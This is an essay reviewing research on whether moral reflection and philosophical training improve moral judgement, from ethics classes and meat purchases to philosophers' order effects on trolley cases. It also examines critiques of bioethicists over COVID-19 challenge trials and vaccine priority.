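A university class gives people more time to reflect than most laboratory experiments do, and researchers can check whether students act on what they conclude. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students read an article, had the option of watching a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

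Students might have said this only because they thought their teachers wanted to hear it, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students used them and the results showed no effect.

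*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), by the same team, found a similar result. This time 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the American philosopher James Rachels. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could examine, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, while meat purchases stayed constant in a comparison group. The researchers had not randomly assigned students to that group, so this study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the first. Together, the two studies make it fairly clear that studying an ethical question can change both opinions and behaviour, at least for a while.

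The results are less informative about whether students' actions became more consistent with their beliefs. On average, opinions and purchases moved in the same direction, as one would expect if students were trying to live by their new beliefs. But the averages don't show whether the students who changed their minds were the ones who stopped buying meat. Some may have come to think that eating meat is wrong but kept eating it, which would make them less consistent than before.

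The share of students who thought eating factory-farmed meat is unethical was 14 percentage points higher in the meat group of the first study than in the charity group. That is a gain in accuracy if eating such meat is unethical and a loss if it isn't. The readings also argued for one side, and a class that read only a good defence of meat-eating might have moved the other way. The experiments are therefore more a test of whether students respond to an argument than of whether they can judge a debate.

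Still, some students may have corrected factual mistakes, such as a belief that farm animals hardly suffer. In the 2023 study, half of the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to their opinions, which suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change what students thought. The film may still have reduced their meat purchases further.

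## Whether trained moral philosophers judge better than other people

The students in those classes thought about one moral question for a short time. Moral philosophers spend years on such questions, so they should judge better than most people if reflection makes moral beliefs more accurate.

### The claim to expertise

Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that trained moral philosophers probably do judge better than other people. Earlier philosophers such as C. D. Broad had held that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. Singer replied that even well-meaning people find it hard to decide what to do, because they have to gather the relevant facts, work out how these bear on their moral views and guard against their own bias. In his view, someone who has practised arguing, understands moral concepts and has plenty of time to think should do this better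 than someone without these advantages.

Philosophers often use an intuition, or quick judgement, about a case as evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a doctor who could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Most people judge that this would be wrong, and philosophers cite that judgement against theories on which only consequences matter. When psychologists showed that order and wording influence ordinary people's intuitions, some philosophers replied that their own intuitions are more trustworthy, an argument known as the expertise defence. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less influenced by irrelevant factors. Weinberg and colleagues (2010) examined the reasons for accepting the defence's empirical premise and found none of them good.

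Someone could accept Singer's claim and reject the expertise defence. Singer distrusts many common intuitions and expects philosophers to do better by reasoning instead of relying on them.

David Archard, a British philosopher, doubts that moral philosophers are experts of either kind, because he thinks modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. A philosopher who tests her theory against the judgement that the doctor must not kill his patient is relying on something her neighbour also knows. Archard rejects several other familiar reasons for doubt, including how much philosophers disagree. He allows that philosophers may be better at developing common-sense judgements into a complete set. That skill could still matter a great deal, because people can know the basic judgements without being good at working out what follows from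 them.

Sarah McGrath asks how anyone could recognise a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster's record by seeing whether it rained when she predicted it would, but we can't make a comparable observation to check a philosopher's claim that eating meat is wrong. We could ask whether the philosopher's other moral judgements seem right to us, but then we would be testing her views against our own, and we would tend to pick an expert who already agrees with us. Although McGrath's argument doesn't rule out moral experts, it explains why researchers have tested philosophers for signs of error, such as order effects, instead of counting their correct answers.

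### Order effects among philosophers

For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed pairs of moral cases to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. One pair was the two main trolley cases, diverting the trolley (Switch) and pushing someone in front of it (Push). Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

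People who saw Push first mostly condemned it and then judged Switch more harshly to match. People who saw Switch first tended to accept it, but they still condemned Push afterwards. So the order changed how many people rated the two acts the same.

| Group | Same rating, Push first | Same rating, Switch first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 68% | 53% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 71% | 55% | 16 points |
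| Philosophers | 73% | 54% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 75% | 50% | 25 points |

The differences between the groups' gaps are small enough to be due to chance, so the table doesn't show that philosophers are worse, but it gives no sign that they are better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar results with two other kinds of case. One concerned moral luck, for example, whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. The other compared doing harm with allowing it, for example, snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one's own.

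*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested two possible explanations for these results, that the philosophers hadn't thought hard enough or that they weren't experts on these particular cases. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors specialising in ethics. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine how they would respond if the case were described differently, and made them wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

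The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the median time people spent on the first trolley case, to 98 seconds compared with 49 for the others. They also made people less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally (39%, compared with 54% of the others). But the order effect was no smaller among people told to reflect. Across all participants, the average rating of Switch differed by one point on the seven-point scale (0.62 standard deviations) depending on whether it came first or second.

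Expertise didn't reduce order effects either. About three-quarters of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment. These philosophers showed order effects at least as large as the rest, even though one would expect them to remember their answer. Among the ethics specialists, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by the results. They still suspect that the most eminent writers on the trolley problem would be immune, but there are so few of them that this would be hard to test.

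### Applying the minimum error rate

Wording had an even larger effect in the same experiment. Participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people, or a nuclear accident that would kill 600. In one version of the disease case, a safe programme would save 200 people for certain, while a risky programme had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. The other version described the same programmes by how many people would die. Across both cases, 79% of philosophers preferred the risky programme when the wording described deaths, but only 32% did when it described lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

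If one programme is the right choice however it is described, the philosophers' average error rate is at least half the gap, or

(79% − 32%) / 2 = 23.5%.

The corresponding minimum for the non-philosophers is 20%. The philosophers' actual error rate would be higher than their minimum. If the risky programme is right, 21% of one group of philosophers and 68% of the other chose wrongly, an average of 44.5%. If the safe one is right, the average is 55.5%. Both averages are close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

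This calculation may be unfair to them, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average. The safe one saves 200, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving 800. A philosopher who thinks either choice is acceptable makes no moral mistake if the wording sways her choice. The trolley cases avoid this problem, since either pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley or it isn't. The ethics specialists' 30-point gap in those cases implies an average error rate of at least 15%, but only 99 people contributed to that comparison, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

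Another defence is that the wording gave people relevant information. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, which would make the safe programme look better than when the wording is about deaths. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that this reading should have influenced people just as much in the second such case they saw, but preferences moved closer to an even split.

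### Principles chosen to fit

The 2012 experiment also seemed to show that philosophers adjust their principles to fit verdicts they have reached for bad reasons. After judging the cases, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is a standard justification for treating Push as worse than Switch. Schwitzgebel reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted it, compared with only 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the moral luck cases also pushed them in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among those with a PhD and competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

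This would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium. If a philosopher accepts a principle because of an accidental verdict, the two will agree, but their agreement will not make either more credible.

But the 2015 experiment didn't reproduce the result. 59% of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The conditions had changed, and too few philosophers took part under the original ones for a direct comparison. Philosophers' views on another principle did shift. Those who judged a version of Push in which a trapdoor drops the victim onto the track were more likely to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him at a distance (32% compared with 22%). The evidence that order influences philosophers' verdicts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they then choose principles to match.

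### Biases that differ between philosophers and others

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested whether people's moral judgments change when a case is about "you" rather than someone else. In a case from Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but offers to free nineteen if a visitor kills the other one. Among 40 undergraduates, 19% said they would be obliged to accept if they were the visitor, while 53% said so of a visitor called Jim. Among 62 philosophers, the difference was reversed, with 36% saying they would be obliged and 9% saying Jim would be. In the Switch case, 89% of philosophers thought it was permissible for them to divert the trolley, but only 64% thought it was permissible for "John". Undergraduates in an earlier study by other researchers had been stricter with themselves than with John.

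Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers' intuitions differ from laypeople's but are no better. But their samples were small, and only about 13 of the 62 philosophers can have said that the visitor was obliged to shoot. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested for this bias in a much larger preregistered experiment and found no significant effect in philosophers or laypeople. They think the bias is probably not real, and mention another failed replication.

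Their experiment tested four other biases. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that lures a shark away from them, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated whether Carl should make a noise that "will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others rated the same act described as resulting in the fisherman's death. This difference in wording influenced laypeople but had no significant effect on moral philosophers. The disease case influenced both groups, though philosophers less than laypeople.

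The preprint *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020) calls this "relatively good news" for the expertise defence. The support is limited, because on average across all five cases, wording clearly influenced philosophers, and the difference between philosophers and laypeople was not statistically significant. Testing five cases also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. In an exchange with Schwitzgebel below the blog post, Wiegmann said that correcting for this would remove the philosophers' advantage in the shark case but not in the disease case. The uncorrected *p*-value for the disease case was 0.006, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. Multiplying it by five, a common and strict correction, gives 0.03, still below the usual limit of 0.05.

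It isn't clear why philosophers did better on the disease case in Horvath and Wiegmann's study than in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the cause was chance or some difference in the participants or materials. He and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics, most of whom had PhDs, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. If long education of any kind makes people less sensitive to wording, philosophers would do better than laypeople but no better than other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made people choose one of two programmes, while Horvath and Wiegmann let them say how far they agreed with a claim.

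Other research gives little reason to think that philosophers judge better. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (Wiegmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that people rate pushing the man more favourably when the case also includes irrelevant alternatives, and that moral philosophers are no less susceptible to this than laypeople. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) used a validated test to measure people's knowledge of the free will debate. It found that extraversion, a partly inherited personality trait, was still linked to judgements about moral responsibility among those with expert knowledge.

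Horvath and Wiegmann sensibly conclude from these mixed results that philosophers may be less biased than laypeople in some cases but can't tell which ones by reflection alone. A philosopher who wants to rely on her own intuition about a case therefore needs experimental evidence about that kind of case.

### How ethics professors behave

Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay beliefs in moral expertise*, found that laypeople expect moral experts to be virtuous rather than formally qualified, but expect medical experts to be formally qualified rather than virtuous.

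To test whether ethics professors live up to this expectation, Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors in a study published in 2014. They asked about matters such as voting, eating meat, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists held stricter views than other professors on some of these matters, but they did not clearly behave better on any of them. For example, 60% of ethicists said it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. Yet 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other departments.

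Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Again the ethicists behaved no better on most matters, but they held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it.

These findings are weak evidence of how well ethicists judge. A doctor who smokes may know more about lung cancer than her patients do, and an ethicist who eats beef may be right that she shouldn't. In the discussion of Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, the philosopher Alastair Norcross said he can think of many situations in which he almost certainly wouldn't do what morality recommends. Good conduct is equally weak evidence of good judgement, since someone may be generous out of habit without ever having thought about charity.

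People's behaviour is some evidence of whether they mean what they say. A professor who calls eating meat wrong but eats steak without hesitation may hold that view less firmly than her answer suggested. But a gap between opinion and conduct doesn't show which of the two is mistaken. Someone who thinks eating meat is fine could say that the ethicists' behaviour was acceptable and the mistake was in their theory.

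### Skill in argument

Defenders of philosophical expertise can object that trolley cases are a poor sample of moral questions. Researchers chose most of them because order or wording was already known to influence ordinary people's judgments, so the results can't show how often philosophers are wrong about lying to a patient or raising taxes. Philosophers also seldom judge two short cases one after the other with no argument in between.

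Philosophers do use such cases in their work, though, and the order in which they meet them might matter there too. One example is the common judgement, which Singer relied on, that diverting the trolley is permissible even if the side track loops back towards the five. Mike Otsuka, a moral philosopher, suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that philosophers may share this judgement only because Thomson introduced the loop alongside the ordinary Switch case. When he showed undergraduates a case like Push and then a version of the loop, most of those who gave an opinion by show of hands called diverting the trolley impermissible. His test was informal, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in a preliminary look at published papers, saw no strong link between the order in which authors presented trolley cases and the views they defended.

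The experiments count much less against Singer's original claim. He expected philosophers to reach better conclusions with time, information and argument, but even the participants told to reflect usually spent less than two minutes on a case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did better than others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports that philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at ignoring inferences that a word usually suggests but that don't fit the context, yet were no less prone to a closely related bias in understanding language.

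Skill in argument would help most where a moral mistake comes from bad reasoning or overlooked facts, and less where the mistake is in the premises. If Maria and Tom were both excellent logicians, they would notice the contradiction in their beliefs about meat sooner, but they could still resolve it in opposite ways. Unstable intuitions are a problem even for those who think reflection determines which moral answers are correct. As Horvath notes, if intuitions only reveal a person's own commitments, a biased intuition can mislead her about them.

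Showing the same bias as laypeople is also compatible with being much more accurate overall. Suppose order decides the answers of 20% of philosophers and 20% of laypeople on a certain kind of question, so that on average half of these people's answers are right. Suppose that among everyone else, 80% of philosophers and 60% of laypeople answer correctly. The philosophers' overall accuracy is then

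0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%,

while the laypeople's is 58%. But if philosophical training had given most philosophers a shared mistake, so that only 40% of the unaffected ones were right, their overall accuracy would be 42%. An experiment on order effects would produce the same result in both situations. Tobia and colleagues accept that philosophers may be more reliable when no bias is at work, but they think anyone who claims this owes some evidence for it. They add that such evidence would be hard to provide, because most methods of checking moral claims that philosophers find attractive themselves appeal to moral intuitions.

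## Whether bioethicists judged worse than the public during COVID-19

Bioethicists work on the ethics of medicine, research and public health, as scholars, hospital consultants or committee members. The pandemic raised urgent questions for them in 2020, and several writers outside the field think they answered badly. The American economist Bryan Caplan, for example, wrote on Econlib in February 2021 that bioethics is to ethics "as astrology is to astronomy".

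Caplan's main complaint is about human challenge trials, which deliberately infect consenting volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Researchers tested the COVID-19 vaccines in field trials instead, vaccinating thousands of people, giving thousands of others a placebo, and waiting to see who caught the disease in daily life. Caplan claims that challenge trials would have been much faster, that bioethicists' opposition was the main reason no country had used them, and that over a million people died during the wait.

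*The Bioethicists Are Mostly Alright*, by Devin Kalish, quotes an interview in which the journalist Matthew Yglesias asked on what authority bioethicists were calling challenge trials unethical. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian philosopher who had taught Yglesias, had signed an open letter supporting the trials. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, had obvious reasons to support them too. Alec Stapp, another critic, said that bioethicists had prevented early challenge trials. These critics make two separate claims, that bioethicists held mistaken views and that those views stopped the trials.

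### How many lives a faster trial could have saved

Caplan's trial would vaccinate half the volunteers, give the rest a placebo, infect everyone a week later and compare the two groups two to four weeks after that. Such a trial needs few people because every volunteer is exposed to the virus. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Moderna's field trial had about 15,000 people in each group, and that 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group developed symptoms. The vaccine therefore prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 11/185), but only about 1% of the placebo group fell ill. Suppose instead that researchers exposed 40 vaccinated and 40 unvaccinated volunteers, that exposure infected half of the unvaccinated, and that the vaccine prevented 90% of infections. They would expect 20 infections among the unvaccinated and two among the vaccinated, a difference too large to attribute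 to chance.

Caplan says his trial could have tested both safety and efficacy in about a month. But the American bioethicist Nir Eyal, a prominent supporter of challenge trials, accepts that they provide no safety data, so researchers would have to establish safety in another way. Researchers also can't infect anyone until they have produced the virus to a medical standard and found a suitable dose. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) reports an estimate that developing a robust method for such trials could take one to two years. Field trials were already about to start, so the scientists who made the estimate thought challenge trials were unlikely to produce an answer sooner.

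The number of lives a faster trial would save is roughly

months gained × deaths per month × share of those deaths that earlier vaccination would prevent.

If 200,000 people were dying each month, Caplan's million would equal five months gained, with vaccination preventing every death in that time. The other rows of the table use less generous assumptions, which are invented.

| Assumptions | Months gained | Share of deaths prevented | Lives saved |
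|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation, and enough vaccine for everyone at once | 5 | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Three months of preparation, and little vaccine at first | 2 | 20% | 80,000 |
| A year of preparation | 0 | none | 0 |

Researchers could have prepared for challenge trials in early 2020 while vaccines were still in development, so the last row may be too pessimistic. The first row is too optimistic, since factories needed many months to make enough doses and people continued to die of COVID-19 long after regulators had approved vaccines. Caplan counts everyone who died during the wait, which is different from counting the people a faster trial would have saved.

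### Risk and consent

In European Pharmaceutical Review's *COVID-19 challenge trials*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman describes three main objections to the trials. The first is that researchers shouldn't expose healthy volunteers to more than minimal risk unless the research might benefit them medically. The second is that intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong. The third concerns how much risk an experiment may impose on its participants as a group.

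Volunteers would have been young and healthy. *Broad Cross-National Public Support for Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Designs* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2020) used 0.03% as a high estimate of the risk of death for an infected young person. If each of *n* infected volunteers has a risk *r* of dying, the chance that at least one dies is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 100 infected volunteers.

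| Each volunteer's risk of death | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.3% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |

Solbakk and colleagues, who opposed the trials, would object that the table assumes we know which row applies. They distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from strict uncertainty, where people know only the outcomes, and ignorance, where people don't know all the outcomes. In 2020 nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Elsey, Manheim and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, mention long COVID as a reminder that such trials always carry some unknown risk.

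This uncertainty matters less to someone who counts only expected deaths. If the trial had a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the 80,000 lives in the earlier table, it would save 80 lives on average, compared with one expected death among the volunteers even in the worst row here. The case for allowing the trials therefore doesn't depend on Caplan's figure of a million, although his claim about how much harm their opponents caused depends heavily on it. Opponents have to argue either that expected deaths aren't all that matters or that the trials would have caused much greater harm outside the laboratory.

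Solbakk and colleagues take the former approach. They appeal to the Nuremberg Code, which judges issued in 1947 after the trials of Nazi doctors. It forbids experiments when there is reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the experimenters are also subjects. They add that earlier guidelines for challenge trials had required treatments for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that doctors had few to offer. They also doubt that anyone could give properly informed consent while so much about the disease was unknown.

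The objection about consent is the weakest of these. Caplan would tell volunteers that the disease is new and could have unforeseen complications, then ask whether they still want to take part. A reader who worked in research ethics rejected Caplan's overall case but agreed with him on this point, noting that researchers routinely warn people about unknown risks in the first human trials of a new drug. If consent required knowing every risk, nobody could consent to those trials either.

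The lack of treatments is a better reason for caution, but it doesn't settle how much risk a well-informed adult may accept for other people's benefit. Surgeons remove kidneys from healthy donors, and supporters of challenge trials argued that volunteers could face much less risk than some organ donors do. Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, also treats the amount of harm that volunteers may accept as the crucial question. People who agree about every probability could still disagree about that amount.

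Other objections depended on testable predictions. Solbakk and colleagues quote the bioethicist Ruth Macklin, who expected payment to disproportionately attract poor people and members of racial minorities. According to Eyal, volunteers tended not to be poor or from racial minorities. Elsey and colleagues cite a study of 1,900 volunteers, who overwhelmingly gave altruistic motives. People who sign up on a website may differ from those who would accept a specific payment, but the evidence so far is against Macklin's prediction.

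### Public trust and the British trial

Some opponents warned that a volunteer's death could make people distrust and refuse vaccines, which could do much more harm than the death itself. If a volunteer's death led to 10,000 more COVID-19 deaths among people who refused vaccination, even a 3% chance of the volunteer dying would cause 300 of those deaths on average. That is more than the 80 lives a trial would be expected to save with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but far fewer than the 8,000 it would be expected to save with a one-in-ten chance.

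Eyal (2022), in *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, examines this argument. Some versions are circular, because they assume the trials are unethical and infer that people will lose trust when researchers behave unethically. He therefore focuses on versions that accept that the trials could be ethical but predict that the public would see them as unethical or doubt the vaccine's safety.

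Eyal found hardly any evidence for these predictions. Opponents often cited Jesse Gelsinger, a young American who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, after which regulators halted research across the field. But Eyal notes that few members of the public have heard of Gelsinger. The case shows that regulators may overreact, and he thinks the right response is to ask them not to. He also mentions a wrong prediction from 2015, when people warned that a placebo-controlled trial of an Ebola vaccine would erode trust. The trial in Liberia had no trouble recruiting, and trust, or at least cooperation, increased there during it.

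A field trial could also damage trust. It gives an experimental vaccine to hundreds of times more people, so a serious accident that seems to be caused by the vaccine is more likely. And people who refuse vaccines tend to worry about the product's safety and seldom mention the ethics of its trial. Eyal adds that if avoiding distrust always came first, researchers should have deliberately slowed the 2020 field trials, because many Americans distrusted vaccines tested so quickly.

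The British government approved a COVID-19 challenge trial in February 2021, the same week that Caplan's post appeared. More than 40,000 people volunteered for a few dozen places. The researchers exposed 36 unvaccinated young adults to the virus. About half became infected and none became seriously ill, but with only 18 infections, the true risk of serious illness could still be as high as about 15%. The trial aimed to find a dose that would reliably infect people. It didn't test a vaccine, and it began after Britain had started vaccinating the public, so it can't show whether an earlier trial would have saved lives.

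Eyal observes that the trial did not destroy trust in vaccines, and that British attitudes to vaccination became more favourable than those in the United States, which had rejected challenge trials. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much, and the British trial didn't show how people would react to a volunteer's death. But Eyal is right that opponents should have looked for evidence for their prediction about public opinion before using it to argue against a potentially life-saving trial. He is an unpaid adviser to 1Day Sooner, an organisation that promotes challenge trials, so he isn't neutral.

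### Vaccinating essential workers or older people first

Yglesias had also clashed with bioethicists over who should get the vaccine first. In late 2020, a committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to recommend who should be vaccinated after health workers and care home residents. Its staff proposed putting essential workers, such as teachers and shop assistants, ahead of people over 65. One of their reasons was that racial minorities, whom the pandemic had hit hard, made up a larger share of essential workers than of older people. Critics objected that older people were far more likely to die. In December the committee compromised by recommending frontline essential workers together with people aged 75 and over, followed by those aged 65 to 74. Britain prioritised people mainly by age.

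The dispute was partly factual. Suppose there are 100,000 doses of a vaccine that prevents every infection. Without it, 5% of older people would catch the virus in the next few months and 5% of those infected would die, while 10% of workers would catch it and 0.1% of those infected would die. Giving the doses to older people would directly prevent 250 deaths, and giving them to workers would directly prevent ten.

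Vaccinating workers first might still save more lives overall if it stopped them from infecting others. It would prevent 10,000 infections among workers, so to make up the difference of 240 deaths, each prevented infection would have to save 0.024 lives elsewhere. If one in 200 of the people infected by workers would die, each prevented infection among workers would have to prevent about five more, and the number would be higher if we also counted the people whom older patients would have infected. Nobody knew in December 2020 how well the vaccines would prevent transmission, so experts could reasonably disagree, but on these invented figures vaccinating workers first would save more lives only if it had a very large effect on transmission.

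Whether saving a younger person matters more because she has longer to live is a moral question. If each older person had ten years left and each worker 40, vaccinating older people would directly save 2,500 years of life and vaccinating workers would save 400, so counting years instead of lives would still favor vaccinating older people. The case for vaccinating workers first would have to rest on reducing transmission, keeping services running, or fairness to groups that had already suffered most. People who agreed on all the figures could still disagree about how many deaths, if any, it would be right to accept for the sake of fairness.

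The largest survey of American bioethicists gives little reason to think they generally favoured workers because of the workers' age. When asked whose deaths it is most important to prevent, 63% said that preventing a death is equally important at any age, according to a reader's comment on *Survey*, an online summary by Leah Pierson, one of the researchers. Pierson suspects that some of them chose this answer because they weren't sure how to rank the ages listed. The American public, by contrast, favours giving younger patients priority for ventilators or vaccines. But the survey question was only about age, so it doesn't show how much weight bioethicists give to racial inequality.

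### What the public thought about challenge trials

Critics of bioethicists can cite strong public support for challenge trials. Broockman and colleagues surveyed 5,920 people in eight countries or territories in May 2020, including the United States, Britain, South Africa and Singapore. About half saw a comparison between a field trial and a challenge trial, and 75% of them preferred the challenge trial. Support was high in every country and among older people, essential workers and racial minorities. It rose to 86% among people who correctly answered questions about how the trials differed. People also thought the challenge trial at least as ethical, with 72% calling it probably or definitely ethical, compared with 68% for the field trial.

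The comparison made the challenge trial look very attractive. In the published example, it produced a vaccine six months sooner, saved 1.2 million lives and infected fewer participants. A participant's death was described as probable in the field trial but very unlikely in the challenge trial. Someone who believed this had almost no reason to choose the field trial, except perhaps an objection to deliberate infection. The result therefore shows that most people think large enough benefits can justify deliberate infection, but not that they would support a trial whose benefits were in doubt.

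Broockman and colleagues told different people that the challenge trial would save between two and six months, and how much time it saved made little difference to their answers. That is reassuring if the true gain was small, but it also suggests that some people preferred the challenge trial for reasons unrelated to speed. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about a challenge trial that would save no time.

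The participants came from an online panel, so they may not represent the public. If the public were evenly split, supporters would have to be about three times as likely as opponents to end up in the sample to produce a result of 75% to 25%. The researchers, who included Eyal, put the figure at 2.78 times after allowing for chance, and they argue that such a large bias is unlikely.

Elsey and colleagues criticised the earlier survey for presenting the benefits of challenge trials as certain. In their own survey of 1,500 American adults in November 2022, they tried to describe the trials more neutrally, mentioning possible benefits and harms and saying that success wasn't guaranteed. They still found substantial support for using challenge trials to develop vaccines. However, they asked about challenge trials in general, not about COVID-19 in 2020, and some of the researchers worked for 1Day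 Sooner. They also cite a British survey in which 69% supported running a COVID-19 challenge trial in the UK. Together, these surveys make it fairly clear that most of the public accepted the idea.

### What bioethicists believed

The accusation also holds only if bioethicists were less supportive than the public, and there is surprisingly little evidence that they were. Besides Korsgaard, the signatories of 1Day Sooner's open letter included Peter Singer, T. M. Scanlon, Shelly Kagan and Julian Savulescu, as well as Eyal and Arthur Caplan, who are both bioethicists in the narrowest sense. Kalish, a graduate student in bioethics, points out that several of the moral philosophers on the list are partly bioethicists and that bioethics courses assign their work.

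Signatories to a letter aren't a random sample, and other bioethicists publicly opposed the trials. Quigley says many bioethicists rejected the trials on ethical grounds. Kalish therefore asked about ten people from his own programme, including two professors. One opposed the letter, one declined to answer and the rest supported it. If eight out of ten supported it, that is slightly more than the 75% of the public who preferred a challenge trial. But even if Kalish had picked the ten at random from all bioethicists, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. He also knew them personally, and some of the programme's faculty had come from Singer's department at Princeton.

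Kalish plausibly attributes the field's reputation to how journalists choose their sources. When a new medical question arises, they look for someone to argue against the apparently sensible answer, and bioethicists are qualified and trained to do so. If 80% of bioethicists support a trial but every news story quotes one of the other 20%, readers will conclude that the whole profession is opposed.

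Some studies of "experts" don't help settle the matter. *Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) found that 36 experts on challenge trials were more willing than 264 members of the British public to let people take part, at every level of risk. But the researchers recruited these experts through a conference on challenge trials, and at least 25 of the experts had helped run such a trial. Some ethics specialists also attended the conference, but the result mostly reflects the views of people who had already chosen to work on these trials.

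Better evidence comes from the Views in Bioethics Survey, whose first results appeared in *Bioethicists Today* (2024), by Pierson, Sophie Gibert and colleagues. They contacted 1,713 people who had presented at the main American bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a bioethics training programme, and 824 (48%) completed the survey. *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion* (Gregg, 2024) compares some of the answers with those of the American public.

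| Practice | Bioethicists who approve | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 87% | 7% say it is always acceptable, and another 24% in most cases |
| Doctors helping patients to end their lives | 59% | About half |
| Paying people for organs such as kidneys | 15% | About half |

The public's figures come from other polls with different wording, so small differences mean little. The gap over paying for organs is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it fits the critics' view that bioethicists want to stop people from taking risks that would help others. The gap over abortion runs in the other direction. Kalish later wrote that the survey had moved him somewhat, but not much, towards thinking bioethicists are further than the public from the views common in effective altruism.

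The survey's second paper, *Bioethicists’ Perspectives on Ethical Research*, covers research ethics, including challenge trials. The bioethicists surveyed broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic, and were divided over whether researchers in poor countries may give participants only the standard of care available locally. The abstract doesn't report how many approved of challenge trials. Even that figure wouldn't show what the same people thought in the spring of 2020, because the researchers collected the answers after the field trials had succeeded and the British trial had ended safely.

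The survey may also miss part of the profession. Bernard Lo, in a commentary printed after Gregg's, notes that American hospitals have about 27,000 clinical ethics consultants, most of whom were not eligible to take part. He expects that the survey underestimated strong opposition to practices such as abortion. The survey is better evidence about academic bioethicists than about hospital ethics consultants.

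### Scholars, committees and regulators

Even if most scholars supported challenge trials, the institutions that apply research ethics might have opposed them. Kalish quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who criticised bioethics for much of an article and then suggested that his real target was "institutionalized public health". Pierson told Chivers that many bioethicists she knew were appalled when the CDC paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine.

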